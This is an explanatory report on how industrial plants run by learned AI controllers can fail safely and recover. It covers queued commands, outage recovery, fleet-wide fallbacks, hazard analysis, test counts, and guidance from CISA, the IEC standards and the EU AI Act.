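Learned controllers often use averages and trends from the past hour as well as the latest measurement, and this stored history can stay unchanged during a disconnection. Suppose the link to the water tank from the earlier sections breaks when the level is 1.6 m and the learned controller has slowed the pump to let the level rise to 2 m. When the link returns, the level is 2.5 m. If the controller still relies on the old level for its first command, it will slow the pump when it should speed it up.

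A gap in the data can also distort a trend. If the steam-heated tank was at 58 °C before a 40-minute outage and at 61 °C after it, the temperature rose by an average of 0.075 °C a minute. A program written for readings five minutes apart would calculate 0.6 °C a minute, eight times too fast, and could cut the steam sharply.

Sending the missing readings after an outage only partly helps. According to BSGIP's *CSIP AUS v1.2 explainer May 2025 release* (2025), a guide to the protocol that Australian grid companies use to control rooftop solar, on-site equipment should store at least six readings while the link is down and send the oldest first when it returns. With one reading every five minutes, six cover half an hour, so a three-hour outage could leave two and a half hours missing. A controller that treated the first reading to arrive as current would also start with a value up to half an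 hour old.

Commands can wait in a queue too. Queueing is useful for email, but a late command to a pump can be dangerous. Network Optix's *[post-mortem] 2025-10-20 07:00 PST Cloud Connectivity Discovery Service Outage* (2025), from a maker of video-surveillance software, reports that customers' delayed email notifications arrived once the queues cleared. In the pump's case, the learned controller might send a stop command during a pause in the inflow. If the queue delivers it 40 minutes later, when the tank is at 2.5 m and filling at 0.05 cubic metres a second, the tank will reach its 3 m limit in just over three minutes.

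Operators may also have changed the plant by hand, for example by switching a pump to manual or closing a valve so that a technician could work behind it. The learned controller has no record of these changes unless someone enters them or the equipment reports them.

### A safe return, in order

Staff should first find the cause of the failure. If a cable broke, they can repair it and confirm that messages get through. If the controller sent bad commands, a restart alone won't fix the problem.

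Next, staff cancel pending commands, which may be waiting in the cloud, in a gateway or in the local controller's own schedule. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 guest column in Water Online, calls for the same step in its title. Cancelling queued commands can still miss one in transit, so the local controller can issue a new session number each time the AI controller returns and reject any command with an old number.

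The Australian solar protocol has a rule of this kind. After a power cut, the control software must delete all its stored commands, return to a default setting and ask the grid company's server for the current commands. If only the communication link fails, the software keeps following the stored commands until they run out. The difference is probably deliberate, because stored commands are meant for periods without communication, whereas a power cut suggests that the grid has changed.

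The third step is to update the controller's data on the plant with new measurements, the actual valve positions and a list of the equipment that operators have put in manual. If the controller uses an hour of history, staff can load that hour from the plant's records with the original timestamps, or wait an hour for new readings. If it retrains on recent data, staff also need to label everything recorded during the outage. Otherwise the controller would learn from the fallback's results as if its own commands had produced them.

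The learned controller can then run in shadow mode, calculating commands without sending them to the equipment. The Yokkaichi model went through a similar trial when it made recommendations for six months.

In shadow mode, staff compare the learned controller's commands with the fallback's and check whether the difference is normal. The commands should usually differ, since the learned controller is there to do something the fallback doesn't. For example, if it usually sets the cooling water 1 to 3 °C below the conventional setpoint but comes back with a setpoint 8 °C below, something is probably wrong with its data or its model. A normal difference is weaker evidence that all is well, because the plant is still responding to the fallback's commands and staff can't see how the process would react to the learned controller's.

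Finally, the plant gives back control gradually, starting from the current output so that the valve doesn't jump. One method is to blend the two commands:

command = fallback + α · (learned − fallback)

Staff raise α, the learned controller's weight in the blended command, from 0 to 1 in steps. If the fallback's command for a valve is 40% and the learned controller's is 30%, the valve goes to 37.5% when α is 0.25.

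Blending suits a single valve but can fail when the two controllers would run different equipment. If one would run chiller A and the other chiller B, an equal blend of their commands could leave both running at a load too low for stable operation. Returning one actuator at a time is also risky at a plant like Yokkaichi, where the model learned to move two valves together and may never have controlled just one of them in training. It is often safer to limit the AI to a narrow range of commands at first and have staff widen it over several hours.

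### A minimum waiting time

A faulty link often recovers for a few minutes and then drops again. If the plant returns control to the AI at every recovery, each cycle adds two handovers, and the fallback may not have time to settle between them. A minimum waiting time prevents most of this. The link must stay up continuously for, say, 30 minutes before the return sequence can finish.

The right wait after a recovery depends on how often the link fails. If dropouts come at random, on average M minutes apart, the probability that the link stays up for W minutes after a recovery is e^(−W/M). For a link that drops every 10 minutes on average, that probability is 5% for a 30-minute wait and 0.25% for a 60-minute wait. Not counting downtime, such a link would stay up through a 30-minute wait about once every three hours and a 60-minute wait about once every three days.

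A longer wait before bringing the learned controller back loses more of its savings after every harmless interruption. A reasonable compromise is to start with a short wait and double it each time the controller drops out again the same day.

### One fault at many sites

A vendor that controls many plants from one cloud service can lose control of all of them at once. Suppose 100 plants each lose their learned controller for four hours a year. If the outages are independent, an average of about 0.05 plants are without their controller at any moment, so one engineer on call could probably handle the outages. If every outage comes from the shared service, the average is the same, but all 100 plants need help during the same four hours.

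The shared part can be the cloud, a telephone network, a vendor's login system or a software update. The *Communication System Failure Guidelines* from AEMO, Australia's energy market operator, include incompatible firmware updates among the causes of communication failure at generators. Solar Victoria, a state government programme, lists offline grid-company servers among the most urgent problems with the state's system for switching off rooftop solar in an emergency.

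A faulty update to a learned model could be worse than a lost link, because the controllers keep sending heartbeats and every site may send the same bad command in the same conditions. Vendors can limit the damage by updating one site first and the others over several weeks, though a winter trial would still miss a fault that appears only in a heatwave.

### Amazon's cloud outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, had an outage on 19–20 October 2025 in which recovery took far longer than repairing the original fault. The automation that failed was conventional. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in the Northern Virginia region, starting with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend.

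Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One AWS program regularly produces a new plan with the current addresses, and three independent copies of another program apply these plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. That night, one copy was unusually slow, and before it finished, another copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its older one, because its check was out of date. The clean-up deleted that older plan, which left DynamoDB's regional address with an empty record and the system in a state that none of the copies could repair. Staff had to correct it by hand.

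In effect, a command had passed an age check but was old by the time it ran. A plant's local controller should therefore check a command's age when the command joins the queue and again just before moving the valve.

AWS staff identified the problem after 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the event began. The event did not end until 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours later.

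Much of that time was spent on EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. Its management software keeps a lease on every physical server and maintains it by checking the server every few minutes. The checks need DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual computers that were already running carried on, but customers couldn't start new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and more attempts joined the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, meaning the system is fully busy but makes no progress.

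The company had no established procedure for it. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. The next system, which sends network settings to new virtual computers, then built up its own backlog, which didn't clear until 10:36 a.m.

The delay in those settings caused another fault. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many computers, remove any machine that fails a health check. Some healthy machines kept failing and then passing the check because their network settings had not fully arrived, so the system repeatedly took them out of service and put them back. The extra work slowed the checks and set off an automatic failover that removed still more working capacity. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 a.m., which fixed the connection errors,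 and turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. A plant could get into the same cycle if it has no waiting time between taking its AI controller out of service and putting it back.

Engineers also restored normal service in stages. They began to relax the limits on new EC2 requests at 11:23 a.m. and finished at 1:50 p.m.

One of AWS's own backups failed because a faulty system was still responding. The customer support website moved to another region as planned. AWS had also designed it to bypass an account-checking system if that system gave no successful response. But the system returned invalid data, so the bypass didn't activate and the website blocked legitimate users.

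AWS switched off the address automation worldwide and promised to correct the fault before turning it back on. It also planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove. This account comes from AWS, which was responsible for the outage, but it is more credible than most vendors' reports because it is detailed and includes embarrassing facts such as the missing procedure.

### Effects on physical equipment

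The best-documented physical effects were in people's homes. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* describes Eight Sleep beds that heated at full power or stayed in a sitting position. One woman had to unplug hers. According to MacTrast (2025), the beds stayed on their last active setting, so some overheated and others stopped cooling. This is the hold-last-command response, and some owners had no way to change the setting during the outage.

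In Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage*, the maker of an automated cat litter box says that all the box's functions would keep working and only the app might be slow, but the article reports that the box stopped cleaning itself. Plant operators have a similar reason to test a vendor's promise of local operation by disconnecting the cloud.

Amazon's own warehouses also seem to have stopped. GeekWire quotes a worker's anonymous post about staying ready for ten hours "in case the system comes back at any moment." A few such posts are weak evidence of how widespread the stoppage was. Citing interviews with people familiar with the situation, Soper (2021) reported in *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc* that an earlier AWS outage, in December 2021, left delivery vans idle because drivers couldn't get their routes.

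These accounts show that losing a remote server can stop equipment that is mechanically sound and still has power, though none of them involves a plant run by a learned controller.

### When thousands of inverters fall back together

A fallback that is safe at one site can cause trouble when thousands of sites use it at once. South Australia's rooftop solar scheme is an example, although it uses a conventional grid model, not AI, to set limits on how much power homes export. *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023), a trial report by the state's local grid operator, SA Power Networks, describes the scheme. Every 15 minutes, software estimates how much solar power each neighbourhood can absorb. It then sends an export limit to each home's inverter, the device that converts the panels' output into grid power. The limit varies between 1.5 and 10 kilowatts (kW) per phase, and a home may have one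 or three phases.

An inverter that loses contact limits its exports to 1.5 kW. SA Power Networks chose this figure because its modelling showed that the grid could always accommodate an average of 1.5 kW per customer. This is a sound fallback for a single home, since such a small export is unlikely to push the local voltage too high, whatever the weather. The company's current offer, described in *Solar Flexible Exports*, has a lower limit of zero for some locations.

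Scattered losses of contact cause little trouble. During the trial, inverters could communicate for only 89.3% of the system's daylight operating time, partly because some got too little sun early and late in the day to start up. But as some inverters fell back, others returned, so the total changed slowly.

On 23 December in one year of the trial, a wrong weather reading stopped the software that calculates the homes' limits. It had already calculated limits for up to an hour ahead, so nothing happened at first. About an hour later those limits ran out, and every home without a manual override fell back to 1.5 kW at the same time. The homes' internet connections were not the problem, but one bad input to a central program had the same effect as cutting off the whole fleet.

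The trial covered only selected areas, and SA Power Networks reports no harm to the grid. The scheme has since grown to 27,000 customers, according to SA Power Networks' *CSIP-AUS Connect* (2025). If each of them were exporting 5 kW on a sunny day and fell back to 1.5 kW, the grid would lose

27,000 · 3.5 kW = 94.5 megawatts (MW)

or about 6% of the state's average demand of 1.5 gigawatts. Other generators could probably cover that. But South Australia has 3 gigawatts of rooftop solar. If half of it were in 5 kW systems that followed the same rule, the loss would be about 1,050 MW, or 70% of average demand. Households would use some of the power themselves, so the real loss would be smaller, but still very large for a grid of that size.

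BSGIP's guide sets out three defences. Inverters must be able to store at least 24 commands, must finish the stored commands before they fall back, and must change their output gradually, by default at 16.67% of rated power a minute. At that rate, a 5 kW inverter takes about four minutes to go from 5 kW to 1.5 kW, and the 94.5 MW loss becomes a decline of 22.5 MW a minute.

The third defence is to make each schedule taper towards the fallback. The server might send limits of 10, 7, 5 and 3 kW instead of four limits of 10 kW followed by a drop to 1.5 kW. In normal service, a new schedule replaces the lower limits before they apply. If contact is lost, they take effect and also protect the local grid against a forecast that has become too optimistic.

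SA Power Networks was also extending the time an inverter waits before it falls back, from 30 minutes to four hours. Most internet faults end within four hours, so the longer wait would mean far fewer homes fall back. But an inverter may then follow an export limit for hours after conditions on the local grid have changed.

### The rebound when supply returns

Demand can jump well above normal when power returns after a cut, an effect engineers call cold load pickup. Electric heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners normally switch on and off at different times. During a cut, buildings warm up or cool down, so nearly all of these appliances switch on at once when supply returns.

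Suppose 10,000 homes each have an air conditioner that draws 2 kW and normally runs a third of the time. Together they draw about 6.7 MW. After a long power cut on a hot afternoon, they all start at once and draw 20 MW, three times as much, until the first homes reach their target temperature. Grid operators limit the surge by reconnecting one area at a time.

Rooftop solar can't help at first because Australian inverters wait one minute after the power returns and then increase their output gradually. They also go back to the default export limit until they receive a new one, and the trial report warns that telephone and internet networks may take longer to recover than the power.

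Learned controllers could produce the same kind of rebound without any power cut. If a cloud service that controls cooling in 200 office buildings fails for three hours on a hot day, the fallbacks may let many of the buildings get slightly too warm. When the service returns, each controller calculates that its building needs full cooling. Each command may be right for its building, but together they could overload a local power line.

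### Staggered timers and random delays

The usual remedy is to make devices act at different times. If 27,000 inverters request new limits from a server every five minutes and spread their requests evenly, 90 arrive each second. If they all send their requests exactly on the hour, 27,000 arrive at once, which programmers call the thundering herd problem. Under BSGIP's guide, each device shifts its requests by a random amount, up to half the interval in either direction, which is enough to spread them over the full five minutes.

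Failed requests need the same treatment. With exponential backoff, a device waits longer after each failure, for example 10 seconds, then 20, then 40. This reduces the load, but devices that failed together would still retry together. The guide therefore also asks for jitter, a random change to each delay.

Random delays also help to spread out physical changes. If each of the 27,000 inverters waited a random time up to 30 minutes before starting to reduce its output, the decline would slow from 22.5 to about 3 MW a minute. A longer timer doesn't spread out the changes if it is the same for every device. After a shared outage, identical four-hour timers all run out together, and an identical 30-minute wait before the return brings every learned controller back at once.

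A random delay before the fallback must be shorter than the time to limit. An inverter can wait half an hour, but the water tank with a stopped pump reaches its limit in six minutes and needs its fallback at once. Sites can delay the return to AI control much longer, because a site that is stable on its fallback loses only some efficiency by waiting. A vendor with 100 cooling plants could bring back two or three, watch them for an hour, and spread the rest over the following day.

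## How to assess fallback, recovery and manual skill

To assess how a plant would cope with a controller failure, engineers first look for situations that leave too little time to respond. They then measure how well the fallback and the operators perform, and estimate how often the two would fail together. The methods come from conventional process safety, and the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

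### Failures and plant states

A failure that is harmless during steady running can be serious during start-up. Engineers can therefore assess each type of failure (dropout, silent failure and bad commands) in each state of the plant, such as steady running, start-up, peak load and maintenance. For each combination, they record the time to limit, how and how quickly the plant detects the failure, what takes over, and what happens if nothing does.

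The tank from the earlier sections has a cross-section of 20 square metres, a permitted level of 1 m to 3 m and a pump that can remove up to 0.10 cubic metres a second.

- In steady running, the level is 2 m and the pump matches an inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second.
- During start-up, the tank has filled to 1.2 m at the same inflow, and the pump should stay off until the level reaches 2 m.
- At peak load, the inflow is 0.09.
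- During maintenance, the tank runs as in steady running, but technicians have taken the local level controller out of service.

In a dropout, the pump holds its last speed. The inflow then rises by a tenth in steady running and maintenance, and from 0.05 to 0.09 at peak load. In a silent failure, the level reading freezes slightly too low, so the learned controller slows the pump until it stops. Timing starts at that point. During start-up, the pump is already off. The bad command is the worst one the pump can carry out, which is full speed during start-up and a stop otherwise.

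| | Steady | Start-up | Peak load | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 67 min | 12 min | 8 min | 67 min |
| Silent failure | 7 min | 12 min | 4 min | 7 min |
| Bad command | 7 min | 80 s | 4 min | 7 min |

An engineer who assessed only a dropout in steady running would report 67 minutes, the best result in the table. The maintenance column has the same times as the steady one, but the local controller isn't there to use them. The other entries therefore matter as much as the time. Four of the twelve might look like this:

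| Case | Detection | Fallback | If the fallback fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, steady | Watchdog, 15 s | Local level controller | Operators have about an hour to prevent an overflow |
| Silent failure, peak load | Comparison with flow meters, 1 min | Local controller with its own level sensor | Overflow within minutes |
| Bad command, start-up | Monitor, 5 s | Local controller stops the pump | The level gets too low and the pump trips |
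| Dropout, maintenance | Watchdog, 15 s | Operators only | Overflow in about an hour |

If the fallback needs a minute to take effect, the start-up case has only 15 seconds to spare. The simplest remedy is to keep the learned controller off until the tank has filled to 2 m, because removing a case is often easier than defending against it.

### What standard hazard analysis adds

A table like this covers only the failures its authors thought of. The process industries have several methods for finding others, all of which predate learned controllers.

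In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to each flow, temperature or command. "No command" describes an ordinary dropout. "Late command" would lead the team to ask what happens if a stop command waits in a queue for 40 minutes.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system component by component. For the level transmitter, the team would list the ways it can fail and trace the effects of each failure. The team would soon find out whether the learned controller and the fallback read the same transmitter.

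A fault tree starts from an event, such as a tank overflowing, and works back through the combinations of faults that could cause it. The tank overflows if the learned controller, the fallback and the operators all fail. But if the controller, the fallback and the operators' screens share a network switch, the failure of that switch alone may cause the overflow.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for control actions that are unsafe even though every component works. An action may be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The method suits learned controllers well. In an earlier example, a controller with no faults saved energy by holding the steam-heated tank at 56 °C, which left the fallback 2 minutes to act instead of 14.

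In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with over 45 years in process automation, argues that the danger comes more from an AI's authority than from its capability. Koelemij would ask what the AI can change, under which conditions, and how directly its decisions lead to physical consequences. Koelemij also warns that changes which look plausible individually, such as a slightly higher setpoint, a postponed repair and a lower alarm priority, can together use up the plant's safety margin. A team that examines one deviation at a time could easily miss them. This is expert opinion without supporting data, but the seven permitted commands that overfilled the tank in an earlier example show the same problem on a small scale.

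### Measuring the fallback

The most direct measure of a fallback is the furthest the process strays after the fallback takes over, as a share of the available margin. If the tank level rises from 2 m to 2.6 m before the fallback starts to bring it down, it has used 60% of the 1 m margin to its upper limit. If the same test used 40% a year earlier, something has probably deteriorated, even though the level never reached the limit.

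The number of times the fallback acts is also useful but easy to misread, because a low number may mean either that the learned controller is reliable or that the watchdog misses failures. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, want developers to report the frequency of fallbacks alongside the collision rate, since a robot that stays safe only by constantly stopping is not useful. In their design, the robot tries four fallbacks in order: stopping, backing up to its last good state, looking for a new plan with more options, and asking a person to take over by remote control. They treat how often the robot reaches each one as a main measure of performance.

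A plant could similarly count how often it falls back to a held output, the local controller, the operators or a shutdown. Ten shutdowns in a year are a serious problem, unlike ten uses of the local controller, which are just a nuisance. The comparison with robots is limited because Zhong and colleagues assume that the robot can always brake safely to a stop, and many chemical units can't stop that quickly.

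Staff should also search the plant's records for occasions when the fallback should have acted and didn't. A count of activations can't include these.

### Measuring recovery

Recovery has two useful end points. The plant reaches stable operation when the process is back in its normal range and stays there, whichever controller is running it. It reaches full service when production is normal and the learned controller is running the plant again. The two can be far apart, as in the AWS outage of October 2025, when the gap was almost 12 hours.

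Stable operation needs a precise definition. For the steam-heated tank, it could mean staying within 0.5 °C of the 60 °C setpoint for 30 minutes. Without the 30-minute requirement, a temperature that kept swinging above and below 60 °C would count as recovered each time it passed the setpoint.

The median and worst-case recovery times are more informative than the average, which can mislead. If nine recoveries take 10 minutes each and one takes five hours, the average is 39 minutes, which isn't close to any of the actual times.

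Time to stable operation matters most for safety, while time to full service matters mostly for cost. Rewarding staff for a quick return to full service may encourage them to skip steps in the return sequence, such as the trial in shadow mode.

### Measuring the operators

Time to diagnose runs from the first sign of trouble on the screens until an operator correctly names the fault. It is worth recording separately from time to first action, because a fast response to the wrong diagnosis can make things worse.

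Errors include missed steps, valves moved the wrong way and corrections that are too large. The number of times a valve changes direction during a takeover is a rough measure of overcorrection, since skilled operators tend to settle a process in a few moves. The plant's records already contain this number.

Assessors should count hours without AI help separately for each person. Suppose a crew of five ran a unit by hand for 40 hours in six months, and one veteran did 35 of them. The other four would have averaged just over an hour each. Even individual hours measure the opportunity to practise, not skill, since the airline pilots in the previous section still flew well by hand with little recent practice.

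All three measures need a baseline from before the learned controller took over, and a plant can't collect one afterward. Without one, if operators take 12 minutes to diagnose a fault after three years of AI control, nobody can tell whether they used to take 5 or 15. A plant with no baseline could compare its operators with those on a similar unit without AI, though the units and crews will differ in other ways. It could also retest its operators after a short refresher. A large improvement would suggest that they once had the skill and were out of practice.

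### How often everything fails

Engineers can use these measurements to estimate how often neither a person nor an automatic system is controlling the process. In the process industries, they do this with layers of protection analysis (LOPA), multiplying the frequency of an initial failure by each independent protection layer's probability of failure.

Suppose the learned controller drops out 12 times a year. The fallback fails once in 100 takeovers, and the operators then fail once in 10. The expected number of uncontrolled events is

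12 · 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.012 a year

or one about every 83 years. Now suppose that the operators are out of practice and fail half the time, or that 5% of dropouts come from a fault that also disables the fallback. In the second case, the fallback fails in 5.95% of dropouts, by the same calculation as in the earlier example of shared faults.

| Operators fail | Dropouts that also disable the fallback | Events a year | Average interval |
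|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | None | 0.012 | 83 years |
| 1 time in 2 | None | 0.060 | 17 years |
| 1 time in 10 | 5% | 0.071 | 14 years |
| 1 time in 2 | 5% | 0.357 | About 3 years |

Faded manual skill makes events five times as frequent, shared faults make them six times as frequent, and the two together make them thirty times as frequent. Both can develop while the learned controller works exactly as before, so neither would show up in its performance figures.

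A clean ten-year record is strong evidence that a plant isn't in the last row, but it doesn't help much in telling the other rows apart. Over ten years, the chance of at least one uncontrolled event is 11% in the first row and 45% in the second, so a plant in either would more likely than not have a clean record. In the last row the chance is 97%.

The calculation assumes that the operators' failures have nothing to do with the fallback's. If the shared fault also freezes their screens, they would probably fail every time it occurs. Even skilled operators would then face

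12 · (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.01 · 0.1) = 0.61 events a year

or one about every 20 months. More training would hardly change that figure. Separate screens and sensors would.

After an uncontrolled event, the safety system can still shut the process down and prevent an accident. The estimate covers only dropouts. Silent failures and bad commands need their own calculations, and their frequency is much harder to estimate because a failure that raises no alarm may never be recorded.

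### How many tests are enough

Staff can count dropouts in a log, but they can learn how often the fallback fails only by using it. If it fails with probability p each time, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each test independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of seeing no failures falls below 5% at 299 tests. So about 300 tests without a failure put the failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence. For any small failure probability p, the number of tests needed is about 3/p.

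| Failure probability to rule out | Clean tests | Time at one test a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 months |
| 10% | 29 | 2.4 years |
| 1% | 299 | 25 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 years |

A single failure along the way raises the requirement for 1% from about 300 tests to about 470.

Few plants could run 300 live tests. A plant that alternated daily between its learned controller and its conventional rules, as in the trials by Luo and colleagues, would complete 300 in about 20 months. Real dropouts also count as tests if staff record what the fallback did, so the plant in the example gets 12 tests a year without having to schedule them.

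The rule assumes that every test has the same chance of failure and that the plant stays the same. Three hundred disconnections in mild weather show little about how the fallback would perform in a heatwave, and a new version of the switching software may behave differently from the one that passed.

Test results also become less reliable with age. If a hidden fault disables the fallback once every 10 years on average, and each test finds it, the fraction of time the fallback is unavailable is roughly half the interval between tests multiplied by the fault rate. That is 5% with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly ones. To keep it below 1%, staff would have to test at least every ten weeks, even if the fallback passed many tests when it was new.

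The figures are more encouraging for operators. Five successful takeovers in a row rule out a failure rate of one in two, the rate assumed in the worst rows of the risk table. Showing that operators fail less than once in 10 takeovers requires 29 successes in a row. A crew of ten who each do three drills a year could reach that within a year, although pooling their results can hide one operator who struggles.

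### Simulations and hardware tests

CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for the purpose, where simple tests are quick to repeat, and then on realistic systems outside production. Operators should test in the running plant only after that.

A simulation can run all twelve combinations in the tank's table thousands of times, in any weather. But it contains only the faults someone put into it, so it won't reveal a corroded valve in the real plant. If engineers trained the learned controller in the same simulator, the controller may also perform better there than in the plant. They can reduce this problem by testing it with recorded data or a separately built model.

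In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real local controller runs with a simulated process. Engineers can pull out the network cable, freeze the level reading, hang the model while its heartbeat continues, or deliver an old command late. They can also switch off the monitor and check whether learned control ends. At one minute per test, 300 tests take five hours, so this is a practical way to reach the sample size for the watchdog and the switching logic. It does not test the plant's pump, valve or wiring.

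### Planned disconnections

Only a live test includes the real actuators and sensors. The first live test should be short and take place on a calm day, with all protective equipment in service and one named person who can stop it.

The test also needs a stopping point well inside the limits. For the tank, staff might end the test if the level falls below 1.7 m or rises above 2.3 m. If the pump stopped completely at 2.3 m, they would still have almost five minutes before the level reached 3 m.

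Once a ten-minute test succeeds, staff can try an hour, then a full shift, and later a test on a hot day or at night. Some problems take hours to develop, such as a chiller that can't restart yet or a crew getting tired. Staff should take particular care to record the first two hours after the handover, which Luo and colleagues' results don't cover.

### Unannounced drills

An unannounced drill can test whether anyone would notice a failure, which a planned disconnection can't do because everyone is watching for it. But surprising the operators of a running plant carries more risk. One compromise is to announce a period of several weeks instead of a date, tell the shift supervisor the exact date, and have a second qualified operator in the room.

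Silent failures and bad commands are better tested in a simulator. Staging a frozen reading in the running plant would mean hiding the real value from people who might need it. Casner and colleagues also used a simulator for their surprise tests of pilots.

Some drills should take place at night and on weekends, when fewer people are on site. If the plan relies on calling in two extra operators, the drill should include phoning them and waiting for them to arrive. Managers also need to decide beforehand how the results will be used, because operators who expect an error to count against them have a reason to hide it.

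### When the test causes the harm

A live test deliberately removes a layer of control, so it can cause the event it is meant to prevent. The worst example is the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when a nuclear reactor exploded during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup diesel generators started. Staff had disabled some of the safety systems, and the reactor was at low power, where its design made it unstable. A delay of several hours had also moved the test to a night shift that hadn't prepared for it.

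Losing an AI controller in a cooling plant is far less dangerous, but staff can easily make the same mistakes when they test for it. They should leave the safety system on, test normal plant states before unusual ones, and cancel a delayed test instead of passing it to another crew.

If each live test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of upsetting the plant, 300 tests have a 26% chance of upsetting it at least once. Where an upset would be dangerous, it makes more sense to run most tests on separate hardware and only a few in the plant. Engineers can also test the valves during a planned shutdown, or with water in place of a hazardous chemical.

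The case for live tests is still strong for most units. During a test, staff are ready and the learned controller is working, so they can usually hand control back to it. Operators who never test the fallback will find out whether it works during a real failure, perhaps at night when nobody is prepared.

### The CISA guidance

CISA and its partner agencies make many of the same points in their joint guidance from December 2025. They tell operators to keep a way to return to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety.

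Each plant needs its own limits. For the tank, the rule might be to leave learned control if no valid command arrives within a minute, or if the level falls below 1.5 m or rises above 2.5 m.

According to CISA, adding AI to a control network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. The agencies want operators to add these failure modes to their existing safety and incident-response procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The table of failures and plant states is one way to list them.

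The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They may also miss safety-related information if the AI misses it. The suggested remedies include clear operating procedures and training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as temperature and vibration sensors or their own senses. These checks would help operators notice a silent failure, but would do less to prepare them to run the process by hand, which requires practice in manual operation.

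The agencies are more cautious about AI control than the companies in the first section. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. At Yokkaichi and Google's data centres, the companies removed the person who approved each action, and the fastest learned controllers act too quickly for anyone to approve their actions.

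Under the guidance, operators should also ask vendors whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and should get control over when its AI features are on. Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can take inappropriate action.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical test for a fallback or for operators. Its only worked example with targets is a fictional project to predict generator failures, which is meant to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. A plant could follow every recommendation and still have a fallback that fails one time in ten. But a single pass mark would have been hard to justify, because the guidance covers everything from building controls to chemical plants.

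### Functional-safety standards

Engineering standards set numerical reliability targets for safety functions, but not for learned controllers as such. IEC 61508, the general standard, and IEC 61511, which applies it to the process industries, grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, SIL 1 means it fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and SIL 2 means between once in 100 and once in 1,000. A function that the plant needs more often, like the fallback with 12 dropouts a year, must instead meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

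Under the 2016 edition of the process standard's first part, engineers also may not assume that ordinary control equipment reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten. In the calculation above, a conventional fallback that fails once in 100 times would count as failing once in 10, and the interval between uncontrolled events would shrink from 83 years to about 8. To claim a larger reduction, the company would have to build and maintain the fallback as a safety function or rely on a separate safety system. IEC (2026) reissued the whole series in June, so engineers should check the current wording.

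The safety functions' independence from the AI matters as much as the numbers. Koelemij argues that an AI should never be able to change trip settings, modify shutdown logic or suppress a safety function. If it could, one bad controller might remove both the first and last layers of protection. In the safer arrangement, which Yokkaichi uses, conventional safety functions protect equipment that an AI controls. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this arrangement.

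The general standard is under revision. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the second edition is still current, and the third should appear in early 2027. Voting on the new version of the second part closed on 13 November 2026. The draft adds requirements on common-cause failures and fault diagnosis functions, two of the weak points in any fallback. The new first part contains more detailed requirements on people's competence, but IEC limits the human factors requirements to the hazard and risk analysis.

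The draft also covers AI in safety functions. According to the scope given by BSI, the British standards body, it applies directly to one class of AI software, broadly the kind that engineers can check with existing methods. It applies to a second class only in combination with another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The part of that document with practical examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments in April 2026.

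### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will legally require some precautions for high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, they apply from 2 August 2028.

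A safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI that the vendor intended just for uses such as performance optimisation or automation counts only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The quality of the fallback may therefore affect a controller's legal status. The controller is unlikely to be a safety component if conventional equipment takes over and the plant merely uses more energy, but it probably is one if nothing takes over and people could get hurt. The examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* fit this distinction. An AI that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. An AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, as is one that works as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water system.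 Records of successful disconnections would strengthen a company's argument that its plant runs safely without the AI.

It is not always clear which systems count as high-risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk, software that detects anomalies on a power grid is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it only warns the control centre of a likely outage. The draft guidelines on classification may still change, and the European Commission says their examples are not exhaustive. Chemical production is not on the list of critical infrastructure, so a European tower like the one at Yokkaichi would not be covered under that heading.

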